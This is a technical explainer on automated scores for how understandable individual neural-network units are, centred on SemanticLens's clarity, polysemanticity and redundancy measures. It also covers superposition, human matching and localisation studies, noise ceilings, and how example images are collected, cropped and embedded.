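# Automated scores for how well people can understand a neuron: clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

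## Neurons, their strongest examples and the cost of asking people

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "tabby cat", by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small components called neurons, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. No one decides in advance what each neuron will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out after training, and its researchers have to ask early on whether a person can understand a single neuron at all. Automated interpretability scores estimate the answer by computation, without asking people.

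*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) proposes the three scores that serve as the main example here, clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy. They are part of a method from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin for inspecting networks. Roughly, clarity is high when the images that most excite a neuron resemble one another, polysemanticity is high when those images fall into dissimilar groups, and redundancy is high when the neurons in a layer duplicate each other.

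### Units and activations

A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The final number is the neuron's activation for that input. For example, a neuron may have an activation of 0 for one photograph and 7 for the next.

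Networks for images often use convolutional layers, in which small sets of weights slide across the picture. Each set produces a channel, which has an activation at every position, and researchers usually average these activations to get one number per image. The difference between a neuron and a channel hardly matters for scoring. The word "unit" covers both, along with anything else in a network whose activation someone can record.

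Researchers can rarely tell what a unit responds to from its weights alone. In a late layer, the weights connect it to units in the previous layer, whose roles are just as unknown. So researchers run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for every image, and look at the images with the highest activations. These images, often cropped to the part that activates the unit, are the unit's example set. The usual dataset is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

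An alternative, called feature visualisation, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to maximise the unit's activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on studying networks unit by unit, recommends using these synthetic images together with real ones. Everything in a synthetic image is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows what causes the unit to activate. Real images show what the unit responds to in practice, including whether a second kind of input also activates it. However, things in photographs often appear together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters to the unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its strongest images would mostly show birds, and a viewer could not easily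 tell whether the unit was responding to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky behind them.

### A dog unit and a cat-and-car unit

Olah and colleagues took most of their examples from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One of its units responds to dog heads. The dogs in its strongest images differ in breed and colour and face left, right or towards the camera, but a person can say within a few seconds what they have in common. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate pathways, and a later unit responds to either.

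Another unit of the same network, 4e:55, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces synthetic images for this unit that contain recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets. This is evidence against the unit responding to a single property that cats and cars share, such as roundness or shine.

Unit 4e:55 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The dog unit's examples are also varied, but they are related to one another, so any score for polysemanticity has to distinguish unrelated examples from merely varied ones. Neurons in language models can be polysemantic too. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts the activations of a language model's neuron into separate meanings before trying to explain them.

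Polysemantic units make it harder to trace how a network computes. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which a researcher cannot study separately.

### Superposition, and why it is a different thing

The leading explanation for why training produces such units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, with each feature spread over several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins with the ideal case, a classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. But real networks may have more features to represent than they have neurons.

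For example, suppose a layer of two neurons has to store three features, A, B and C. The network can assign them the activation patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. To read off A, a later layer takes the first number and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. When only A is present, the reading is 1. When only B is present, the first number is −0.5, so the reading is 0. When A and B occur together, the first numbers add up to 0.5, so the reading for A is half of what it should be. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such errors "interference". They do little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features then seldom occur together. The activation of each neuron in this layer depends on more than one feature.

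Larger layers can hold far more features this way. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, which rarely appear in the same photograph as cars.

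Polysemanticity is an observation about a unit, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, though people use the two words interchangeably. For example, a network that has to multiply two numbers, x and y, can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4 and devote some neurons to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find that a "sum" neuron responds to both and will be inclined to call it polysemantic. But the layer has only two quantities to represent and plenty of neurons to represent them, so nothing is in superposition. The neuron looks polysemantic because the researcher described the input as x and y, while the network uses their sum and difference.

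Sometimes an apparent mixture is a single feature that the observer has no word for yet. A family of units in InceptionV1 at first baffled Olah and colleagues, but seemed simple once they saw that the units respond to fine-grained texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. This pattern helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background.

A score computed from a unit's examples can show that the examples look unalike, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. More neurons per layer might relieve superposition. They would not help the multiplying network, where a change of coordinates would, or the texture units, where the observer needed to change.

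### Sparse autoencoders

A common remedy in this literature is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers attach to a layer of a trained one. It takes the layer's activations, say 500 numbers, re-expresses them as the activations of a much larger set of features, perhaps several thousand, and then reconstructs the original 500 from those. Training penalizes both errors in the reconstruction and having many features active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one thing, so that the cats and the cars that shared a neuron end up in separate features, but this has to be tested in each case. A feature has an activation for every input, and therefore an example set, so it counts as a unit and the same scores apply to it.

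### Comparing images by the angle between vectors

To score a set of examples, a program needs a measure of similarity that rates two dog heads facing in opposite directions as alike, and a cat's face and a car's bonnet as different. Comparing pixels will not work, because the two dog images may have almost no matching pixels.

The usual solution is an embedding model, a separate pretrained network that converts each image into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions, and it places an image near the text that describes it. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone. Both models tend to give images with similar content vectors that point in similar directions, but what counts as similar depends on the model's training, and a person might not agree.

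Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. For vectors x and y it is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result lies between −1, for opposite directions, and 1, for the same direction. A value of 0 means a right angle.

Suppose an embedding model used only two numbers per image and gave one cat's face the vector (3, 4), another cat's face (4, 3) and the front of a car (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. For the two cats, the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by the product of the lengths, 25, gives a similarity of 0.96. For the first cat and the car, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. For the second cat and the car, it is 16 − 9 = 7, which gives 0.28. Changing the first cat's vector to (6, 8) would double its length but leave every similarity the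 same. A unit with these three images as its example set has one high similarity and two low ones, so a program can identify the car as the odd one out from these numbers alone. The SemanticLens scores summarise such numbers in different ways.

### What it costs to ask people

Researchers can show a unit's example set to people and find out whether they understand it, but only for a few units, so they need automated scores for the rest. The largest such study, by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023, collected more than 130,000 responses from online workers on 767 units in nine image models. It cost at least 12,000 US dollars, according to the 2024 follow-up *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel.

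That is not a large sum for a laboratory, but it covered only about 84 units per model, and GoogLeNet, a small network by present standards, has about seven thousand. Testing all of them would take over 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 dollars, by the 2023 study's estimate. The researchers calculated that they needed about 86 units per model and 30 answers per unit to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two models, because people guess and get bored, and units within one model differ a good deal.

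The 2024 follow-up aimed to compare 835 models, with more than 70 million units between them, and estimated that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. At 12,000 dollars for 767 units, the price is nearly 16 dollars a unit, or about 1.1 billion for 70 million units. The GoogLeNet estimate implies a much lower price, less than 4 dollars a unit, probably because the original study tested many of its units in more than one way. At that price the total would be about 250 million. No interpretability group has either sum to spend on a survey, so testing this many units with people is unaffordable either way, but the billion is best read as an order of magnitude.

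Researchers who want human judgements settle for very few. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used six raters, two of them AI models, to judge images that several methods had generated for 100 sparse autoencoder features. A pilot study this small can catch a large difference between methods, but it could not rank the thousands of features in one autoencoder, let alone track them through training, when every unit changes from day to day.

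### Proxy measures

A proxy measure is a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for one that is hard to observe. Here, the proxy for how well people understand a unit is computed from the similarities between the unit's examples. Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* presents its measures as a way to make models more interpretable "without the need for costly user studies". The 2024 follow-up pursues the same goal with a different measure, the Machine Interpretability Score, which estimates how often a program that compares images would pass the test that people took in 2023.

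The first test of any such proxy is whether it agrees with people. Researchers can check this on the few hundred units for which human answers exist, though much depends on the task people were given. A proxy that agrees with people on average may still miss some things, so researchers also need to check what it misses. An example set contains only a few dozen of the images that activate a unit most strongly, and the unit may behave differently on the thousands of images that activate it moderately.

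The hardest question is whether an automated score remains a good proxy for human judgement once someone optimises it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel present optimisation as a main attraction of such scores, writing that "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". A network trained for a high similarity score might learn units that each respond to one recognisable thing. It might also raise its score by learning units whose strongest images share only features to which the embedding model gives a lot of weight, such as a colour cast or a grassy background.

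## How people's understanding of a neuron is tested

An automated score predicts how people would do on some test, so its meaning depends on the test. Researchers have asked people to match images, click on the part of a photograph that activates a unit, describe a unit in words, and say how confident they feel. These tasks sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same network.

### The two-choice matching test

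Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the best-known of these tests in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants only match pictures, so they need no knowledge of neural networks.

In the version of the test that Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2023, one side of the screen shows nine images that activate a unit very strongly, and the other side shows nine from the bottom of its activation range. Two new images appear in the middle, one from each end of the range. The participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating images and, in the same click, rates their confidence from 1 to 3. A coloured frame then shows whether the answer was right. A unit's score is the share of answers that are correct, which would be about half if participants were guessing.

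To build the trials for a unit, the researchers ranked the ImageNet training images by how strongly they activated it. They used the top 180 as reference images and the next 20 as query images, and did the same at the bottom of the ranking. They split each set of 180 into nine bands and took one image from each band for every trial, so that no trial had much stronger references than another. Three people answered each of ten trials, giving 30 answers per unit.

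In the original experiment, Borowski and colleagues found that participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when the references were photographs and in 82% when they were synthetic images from feature visualisation. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs.

A participant who passes has usually noticed something that the strongest images share and recognised it in a new one. They may not be able to name it, and they may be wrong about which part of the image matters. Someone who mistakes the feather unit for a bird unit would still pass nearly every trial. A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tried to test whether people know which part matters. It showed 323 crowd workers two copies of an image, each with a patch covering a different place, and asked which patch changed the unit's activation less.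 Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did, according to Zimmermann and colleagues. Synthetic images ought to have helped more, since they contain only what drives the unit.

The test is also easy. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a query image ranked between 181 and 200 is in the top 0.02%. In 2023 the researchers repeated the test on two models with less extreme query images. Accuracy fell sharply even with images at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does. With synthetic references, it fell almost to the level of guessing. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones, so a high score in the standard test is weak evidence that people understand a unit's behaviour in general.

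Participants can also pass by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn and so does one of the two query images, they can choose the other without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongest images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, and leaving the rest of the trial unchanged. Without elimination, participants would have been guessing, but they were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, two of the models from the 2023 study.

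The real baseline is therefore above 50%, and it differs between models. In 2023 ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines, which reverses the order, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. Another way to correct for the baseline is to divide each margin by the largest one possible, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32. Both models then get roughly 57%. I would not read anything into a three-point gap on this test, in either direction.

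### Nine models and a public dataset

Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether larger networks are easier to understand. There were two reasons to expect this: a larger network has more units, so it has less need for superposition, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. Their nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

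Scale made no practical difference to how well people understood the units. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine models. The models' ImageNet classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it did not predict how well people understood their units.

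How well people understood a unit did vary from one unit to another, even within one model. The researchers published their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) so that others could look for something that predicts these differences. For each answer, it records the choice, the confidence rating, the reaction time and the images that the participant saw. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed every quality check. The other 43% were unusable for the main analysis, even though the researchers had recruited only workers with an approval rate of at least 99%. These responses came mostly from people who missed obvious trials, hurried, took suspiciously long or kept choosing the same position on the screen, and from some who took part twice.

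The researchers tried two predictors themselves, and both failed. One was how localised a unit's activation is, since a person may find it easier to spot what a convolutional unit detects if the activation is concentrated in one place. They computed the average local contrast of each unit's activation maps over the ImageNet validation images. For each model, they compared this with the units' scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlations lay between −0.24 and 0.14.

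The other predictor was sparseness, on the theory that a unit which rarely activates responds to something specific. They measured it as the share of positions in the map with no positive activation, and as the share of images with no positive activation anywhere. Neither measure was strongly related to the human scores. Both predictors describe how a unit activates but not what is in the images, whereas similarity scores such as clarity and the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) start from the images themselves.

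### The noise ceiling

Thirty answers give only a rough measurement of a unit, which limits how well any automated score can appear to do. If people would choose correctly for a unit 80% of the time in the long run, thirty answers will contain 24 correct ones on average. But the count can easily be anything from 20 to 28, so the measured score can be anything from 67% to 93%.

The standard deviation of such a measurement is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of answers. With 30 answers, it is 0.073 for p = 0.8 and 0.09 for p = 0.5, the worst case. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 answers because they were willing to accept a standard deviation of about 0.1.

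Now imagine a perfect automated score, equal to the true rate of every unit. It would still not correlate perfectly with the measured rates, because they contain noise that nothing could predict. If the true rates have a standard deviation of a across units, and the noise has a standard deviation of b, the highest possible correlation is

a / √(a² + b²).

This is the noise ceiling, which is 0.81 when a = 0.10 and b = 0.073. An automated score that reaches a correlation of 0.65 on such data has achieved 80% of the highest correlation possible, even though 0.65 looks mediocre. Collecting 120 answers per unit would halve the noise and raise the ceiling to 0.94.

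The ceiling also depends on which units are in the sample. If they are all about equally easy, with a = 0.05, the ceiling drops to 0.56, even though the people answering are just as reliable. Correlations from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with its ceiling.

Noise does not explain why the two predictors failed. Even if the noise ceiling in the IMI data were only 0.8, correcting for it would change the strongest correlation with local contrast from −0.24 to about −0.30, and the theory predicted a positive correlation.

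### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed tasks with no wrong image to eliminate. They tested six vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process the patches together. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, general-purpose models that learn from very large image collections with captions or without any text. They used sparse autoencoder features from the end of each network as the units, because individual neurons are often polysemantic.

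To compare features that have similar functions, the researchers chose one image for each of 559 broad categories and took the three features that mattered most in classifying that image. This gave 1,677 trials per model and about 5,900 different features in total. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed the roughly 13,400 that came from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

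Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature fires. They then did one of two tasks.

The localizability task asks where a feature fires. The participant gets a new photograph and clicks on the spot where they expect to find the feature, and the program looks up the click in that photograph's own heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

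- 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m;
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

For example, if a feature fires in one small spot, most pixels are colder than average, and m might be 0.8. A click at p = 0.9 then scores 0.75, and a click at p = 0.4 scores 0.25. If the heat is spread evenly enough that m is 0.5, the same click at p = 0.9 scores 0.9.

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance. But random clicking would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.35 for the small spot and 0.5 for the spread-out feature. The scoring therefore gives no advantage to features that fire in one place.

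In the semanticity task, participants write one sentence describing what a feature represents and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average cosine similarity, computed with CLIP, between the description and small crops from the nine photographs. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, which is the same calculation as clarity but applied to sentences instead of images. Plausibility depends on how accurately CLIP matches text to images, though six other models that embed both gave broadly similar results.

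The four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on every measure of performance. ViT-B had a median localizability of 86 out of 100, against 71 to 80 for the foundation models. Its agreement was 0.519, against 0.433 to 0.458. Its median plausibility was 0.273, against 0.253 to 0.266, a gap that is more meaningful than it looks because unrelated descriptions already score 0.19.

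### Feeling sure and being right

Of the six models, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence rating, 3.68 out of 5, but the lowest localizability and agreement. People felt they understood its features, yet they clicked in the wrong places and described the same feature in different ways.

In the 2023 matching test, answers given with high confidence were more often correct for almost all models when the references were photographs, but for two models at most when the references were synthetic. It seems that a person's confidence can help separate their own easy trials from their hard ones and still be useless for comparing networks.

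There are two kinds of human data. A performance test has a right answer that comes from the network, such as which image activates the unit more. A rating of perceived clarity records how coherent or understandable something looks to a person, and it can't be checked against the network. An automated score could predict ratings very well and performance badly, because nine similar-looking photographs can make people confident in an explanation even if it is wrong. It is therefore important to check which kind of question people answered in the user studies behind clarity and polysemanticity, which are described later.

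### Does it matter how localised a unit is?

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the six models that correlated with human success. They found no significant correlation with performance on ordinary benchmarks. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability was −0.48, which is not significant with six models, and the results for image segmentation and object grouping were not significant either.

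Locality did. They measured it with the Hoyer index, which for a heatmap x of n pixels is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the (non-negative) pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the length of x as a vector. With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0. The researchers averaged H over the nine strongest images of each feature and then over all of a model's features. The result correlated with localizability at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82.

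The other property that correlated with human success was coarse-grained alignment, which is how closely a model's similarities between broad categories match people's. For example, if people consider a buffalo more similar to a spider than to grass, a well-aligned model places it closer to the spider too. On one dataset of human judgements, coarse-grained alignment correlated with all three measures at about 0.85. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Alignment on fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, had no clear relation to any of the measures.

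The researchers computed around thirty correlations, each across only six models, so one or two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The results for coarse alignment, with p-values around 0.03, could be chance findings. The correlation between locality and plausibility is too strong to be one, but the same heatmaps that define locality also determine where the plausibility crops come from and how clicks are scored. Agreement between descriptions is the only measure scored without the heatmaps, and its correlation with locality is only just significant (p = 0.048). Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that locality and alignment may be correlated across these models, and six models are too few to separate the two.

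At first sight this contradicts the 2023 analysis, in which localised activation predicted nothing. But the two analyses differ in almost everything:

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | Colin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | channels of convolutional networks, from many layers | sparse autoencoder features at the end of vision transformers |
| Measure | local contrast of activation maps | Hoyer index of heatmaps |
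| Images | the whole validation set | each feature's nine strongest |
| Human task | choose between two images | click on a location or write a description |
| Comparison | between units of one model | between the averages of six models |

The last row matters most. A property can distinguish models without distinguishing the units within a model. Similarly, countries with more doctors per person may have healthier people, even though the patients who see the most doctors are not the healthiest. The choice of task probably matters too, since people can match whole images without knowing where a unit fires. Local contrast is also a poor measure of concentration, because a map with many scattered bright spots has high local contrast.

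I don't think the results conflict, but they don't show whether locality would help anyone pick out the understandable units of a single network, as a per-unit score must. Correlating the Hoyer index with localizability across the features of one model would test this more directly. However, the localizability data would be noisy, because each feature has only about one to three clicks. Colin and colleagues chose to test many features with only a few clicks on each after a pilot study suggested that this gives a more stable average for a model. That is sensible for comparing models, but validating a score for individual units requires many answers about each unit, as in IMI.

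### Getting more out of fewer answers

Crowd studies can be much cheaper if researchers choose carefully what to ask. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Top Activations* for a related question, whether a text explanation such as "lizard" describes a unit correctly. Most earlier studies showed people the images that activated the unit most strongly and asked whether the text fitted. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to measure the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of a lizard across the whole dataset, so that an explanation also scores lower if lizards often fail to activate the unit. Having three people label 50,000 images for one unit and one explanation would cost about 600 dollars.

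Labelling a random sample does not work well, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain a lizard, a random sample of 180 will usually contain none. The researchers instead sample the images that are likely to contribute most to the correlation. Image i contributes the product of its standardised activation and the standardised presence of the concept, āᵢ · c̄ᵢ. They know the activation but need people to label whether the concept is present, so they choose images using an estimate from SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. They spread a fifth of the sampling probability evenly across all images, in case the estimate is wrong.

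This sample contains far too many lizards, so the estimate corrects for this by giving each image the weight p/q, where p is its probability of being picked under random sampling and q is its actual probability of being picked. An image that was 20 times as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts for a twentieth as much. The method needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. In an earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), sampling by activation alone also beat random sampling, and this simpler method is useful when no model can guess the concept.

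The other saving comes from combining the raters' answers better, which reduces the number of ratings needed by about a factor of three. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time, and when a concept is rare, even a small error rate produces more false positives than true ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the concept is present, given the answers. Suppose that 5% of images contain a lizard. If two of three raters say yes, the odds that the image contains one are (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.77 / 0.23), a probability of 15%, although a majority vote would have counted it as a lizard. If all three say yes, the probability is still only 66%.

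Together the two techniques cut the cost of a study of 1,000 pairs of units and explanations from around $90,000 to $2,160, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image. Taking the prior probability from SigLIP instead of fixing it at 5% improves accuracy further, but the result then no longer depends only on human ratings. The explanation method that came first in the main comparison had learned from SigLIP's labels. It still came first with the fixed prior, but by a smaller margin.

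At $2.16 a pair, one explanation for each of the 767 units in IMI would cost about $1,650, compared with $12,000 for the original study, but this would measure something different. Even the best explanations in the study had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the activations. A correlation that low can mean that the description is bad or that no short description would fit the unit.

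## Collecting and embedding a neuron's examples

To compute clarity, polysemanticity, redundancy and similar scores, a program first collects each unit's set of example images, crops them and embeds them. The scores are short formulas applied to the resulting vectors, so a mistake in these shared steps affects every score.

Each step involves a choice. Dreyer and colleagues used different settings for different purposes:

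| | ImageNet classifiers | Skin-lesion classifier | Training experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images to search | 50,000 | 2,533 | a few dozen ImageNet classes |
| Examples per unit | usually 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Embedding model | MobileCLIP for search and labels, DINOv2 for scores | WhyLesionCLIP | DINOv2 |

### Which images to search

An example set can only contain what is in the dataset. If a unit responds to scorpions and the dataset has none, its strongest images will show whatever comes closest, and the unit will look vague or seem to detect something else. Researchers therefore search images of the kind the network was built for. Dreyer and colleagues used held-out test images instead of synthetic ones because synthetic images often don't resemble the training data.

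The size of the dataset also affects how strongly the top examples activate a unit. Thirty examples out of 50,000 are the top 0.06%, but 20 out of 2,533 are the top 0.8%, and the last of those may activate the unit much more weakly. Dreyer and colleagues found that, for the skin-lesion classifier, the twentieth image still produced, on average, more than 40% of the unit's highest activation.

They don't report such a check for the training experiments, where the dataset was probably smaller still. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if the examples came from those, the set for a unit that responds to exactly one class would include every picture of that class. A unit with a narrower trigger, such as close-up flamingo feathers, would have too few good examples, and the weaker ones that filled out its set would lower its clarity.

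### One number per image

The program has to reduce a convolutional channel's activation map to one number before it can rank the images. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the map usually has 7 × 7 positions. Suppose a small bird in one image produces an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, while the leaves in another image produce 0.5 everywhere. The leaves rank higher if the program takes the average (0.5 versus about 0.2), but the bird ranks higher if it takes the maximum (10 versus 0.5).

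Averaging a channel's activations over all positions in an image favours large objects and textures that fill the picture, while taking the maximum favours small, sharp responses, including flukes at one position. The wrong choice may make the examples look scattered even though the channel has one clear trigger.

Dreyer and colleagues use the average by default. To compare it with the maximum, they labelled 200 units in each of five networks by matching the examples' vectors to the vectors of candidate words. They then used an image generator to make 40 pictures of each label and measured how strongly the unit responded to them. A score of 1 means that no other label produced a stronger response, and 0 means that none produced a weaker one.

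With MobileCLIP, the labels scored 0.542 when the program ranked images by average activation and 0.537 when it used the maximum, with standard errors of about 0.03. The researchers call the advantage of averaging slight but consistent, but averaging scored higher in only three of their six combinations of embedding model and prompt wording. The choice seems to matter little for labels, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison for clarity or redundancy.

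A vision transformer has one activation per image patch. The program can average these or read the activation from a special token that summarises the whole image. The transformer layers that Dreyer and colleagues studied have no ReLU, so a strongly negative activation may mean as much as a strongly positive one. They therefore treat each unit as two, one with the images that have the most positive activations as its examples and one with those that have the most negative. Ranking by absolute value instead would mix the two groups and could make the unit look polysemantic.

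### How many examples to keep

One odd image has a large effect on the score when there are few examples, because it is in 2/n of the pairs among n examples. That is 40% of the pairs for 5 examples but less than 7% for 30. Larger sets also include images that activate the unit less strongly, and these tend to be more varied. Scores based on different numbers of examples are therefore not directly comparable.

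Dreyer and colleagues report that the average of a unit's vectors has converged at 30 examples on ImageNet. They again base this on the quality of the labels, which they measured with 5 to 50 examples. For two ResNets, the quality levelled off after 15 to 20 examples. For two networks of the older VGG design, the labels were best with 5 examples and got steadily worse as the researchers added more, at least when they ranked images by maximum activation. When they ranked them by average activation and used a suitable embedding model, the quality stayed fairly stable.

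Their explanation is that VGG units are less clear to begin with, so extra examples blur the result. So 30 is a reasonable default for ResNets, but anyone studying another kind of network should check how much the scores change with 15 or 50.

### Cropping to what the unit responded to

A unit may respond to a small part of a photograph, but an embedding model represents the whole photograph, so the rest of it can raise or lower the similarity between two examples. As a simplification, suppose that an image's vector is the sum of a subject part and a background part of equal length, and that unrelated parts are at right angles. Images of two unrelated subjects on the same lawn then have a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, and images of the same subject against two unrelated backgrounds have a similarity of 0.5 instead of 1. If cropping halves the length of the background part, the two similarities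 become 0.2 and 0.8.

Embedding whole images can also make different units look like duplicates. The same portraits may most strongly activate both a unit for noses and a unit for eyes. Without cropping, the two units would then have identical vectors, and the redundancy score would count one as a copy of the other.

Dreyer and colleagues find the relevant part using Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). CRP extends an older method that works backwards through a network and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs according to how much they contributed. In the simplest version, if a unit has an activation of 6 and received 4 from one input and 2 from another, it passes a relevance of 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. Each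 input then divides its share in the same way, until the relevance reaches the pixels. Starting from a single unit gives a heatmap of the pixels that activated it.

The program blurs this heatmap and crops the image to keep every pixel whose value is more than 1% of the maximum. This threshold is low, so the crop often includes some of the surroundings. A much higher one would leave fragments, which the embedding model might not recognise after enlarging them to its usual input size.

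For a convolutional channel, the program ranks images by their average activation over all positions, but the heatmap starts from the position with the highest activation. If a channel responds to a texture across the whole image, the crop may show only one patch of it.

CRP did not yet work for vision transformers, so Dreyer and colleagues used a cruder method. They took the grid of the unit's activations at each image patch, typically 14 × 14, and enlarged it to the size of the image to serve as the heatmap. But the patches exchange information in every layer, so a high activation at one patch may come from something elsewhere in the image. A crop can then miss what the unit responded to, which would lower the unit's clarity score. When a transformer scores worse than a convolutional network, the cropping could explain part of the gap.

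For display, the researchers also darken pixels inside the crop with less than 2% of the highest relevance, so the examples in their paper show less background than the images they embed. They don't darken pixels before embedding because the embedding model may not have been trained on partly blacked-out images, and its vectors for them could be unreliable. Dark patches might also cause the model to give unrelated examples similar vectors.

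The program can also choose examples by relevance instead of activation, picking the images in which the unit contributed most to the network's answer. It can restrict these images to one class. Achtibat and colleagues show this for two channels of a VGG-16, with separate example sets for the three classes in which each channel matters most. Restricting the examples to one class helps explain what a channel does for that class, but it is less suitable for scoring because images from a single class resemble each other anyway.

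### Leaving out inactive units

Some units hardly ever activate. If a unit's activation is 0 for every image, all the images tie for first place, and its example set depends on how the program breaks ties. A random mixture of images would give the unit a low clarity score. But if the program takes the first images in a dataset sorted by class, the unit might get 50 pictures of the same kind of fish and a high clarity score. Several such units would have the same 50 pictures, which would also raise the layer's redundancy score.

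In their training experiments, Dreyer and colleagues removed every unit whose relevance to the network's output stayed below 0.5% on all test images. This also removes units that activate but have almost no influence on the output. The choice of threshold can therefore change a layer's average scores even when the network stays the same, so a comparison between two networks should state how many units remain in each.

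### Choosing the embedding model

Dreyer and colleagues used MobileCLIP, a compact version of CLIP, to search for and label units because these tasks require a model that handles both images and text. They used DINOv2 by default for the interpretability scores, which need only images. They also tested OpenAI's original CLIP and a version trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. In the labelling experiment, the best scores were 0.542 with MobileCLIP, 0.523 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.491 with the LAION version. These scores don't measure how well each model agrees with people.

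An embedding model with little training on the subject may fail to distinguish images that differ in important ways. A general-purpose model, for example, may give most close-ups of skin lesions similar embeddings. Every unit of a melanoma classifier would then appear clear, and the whole layer would appear redundant. For this reason, Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin-lesion images, for their medical classifier.

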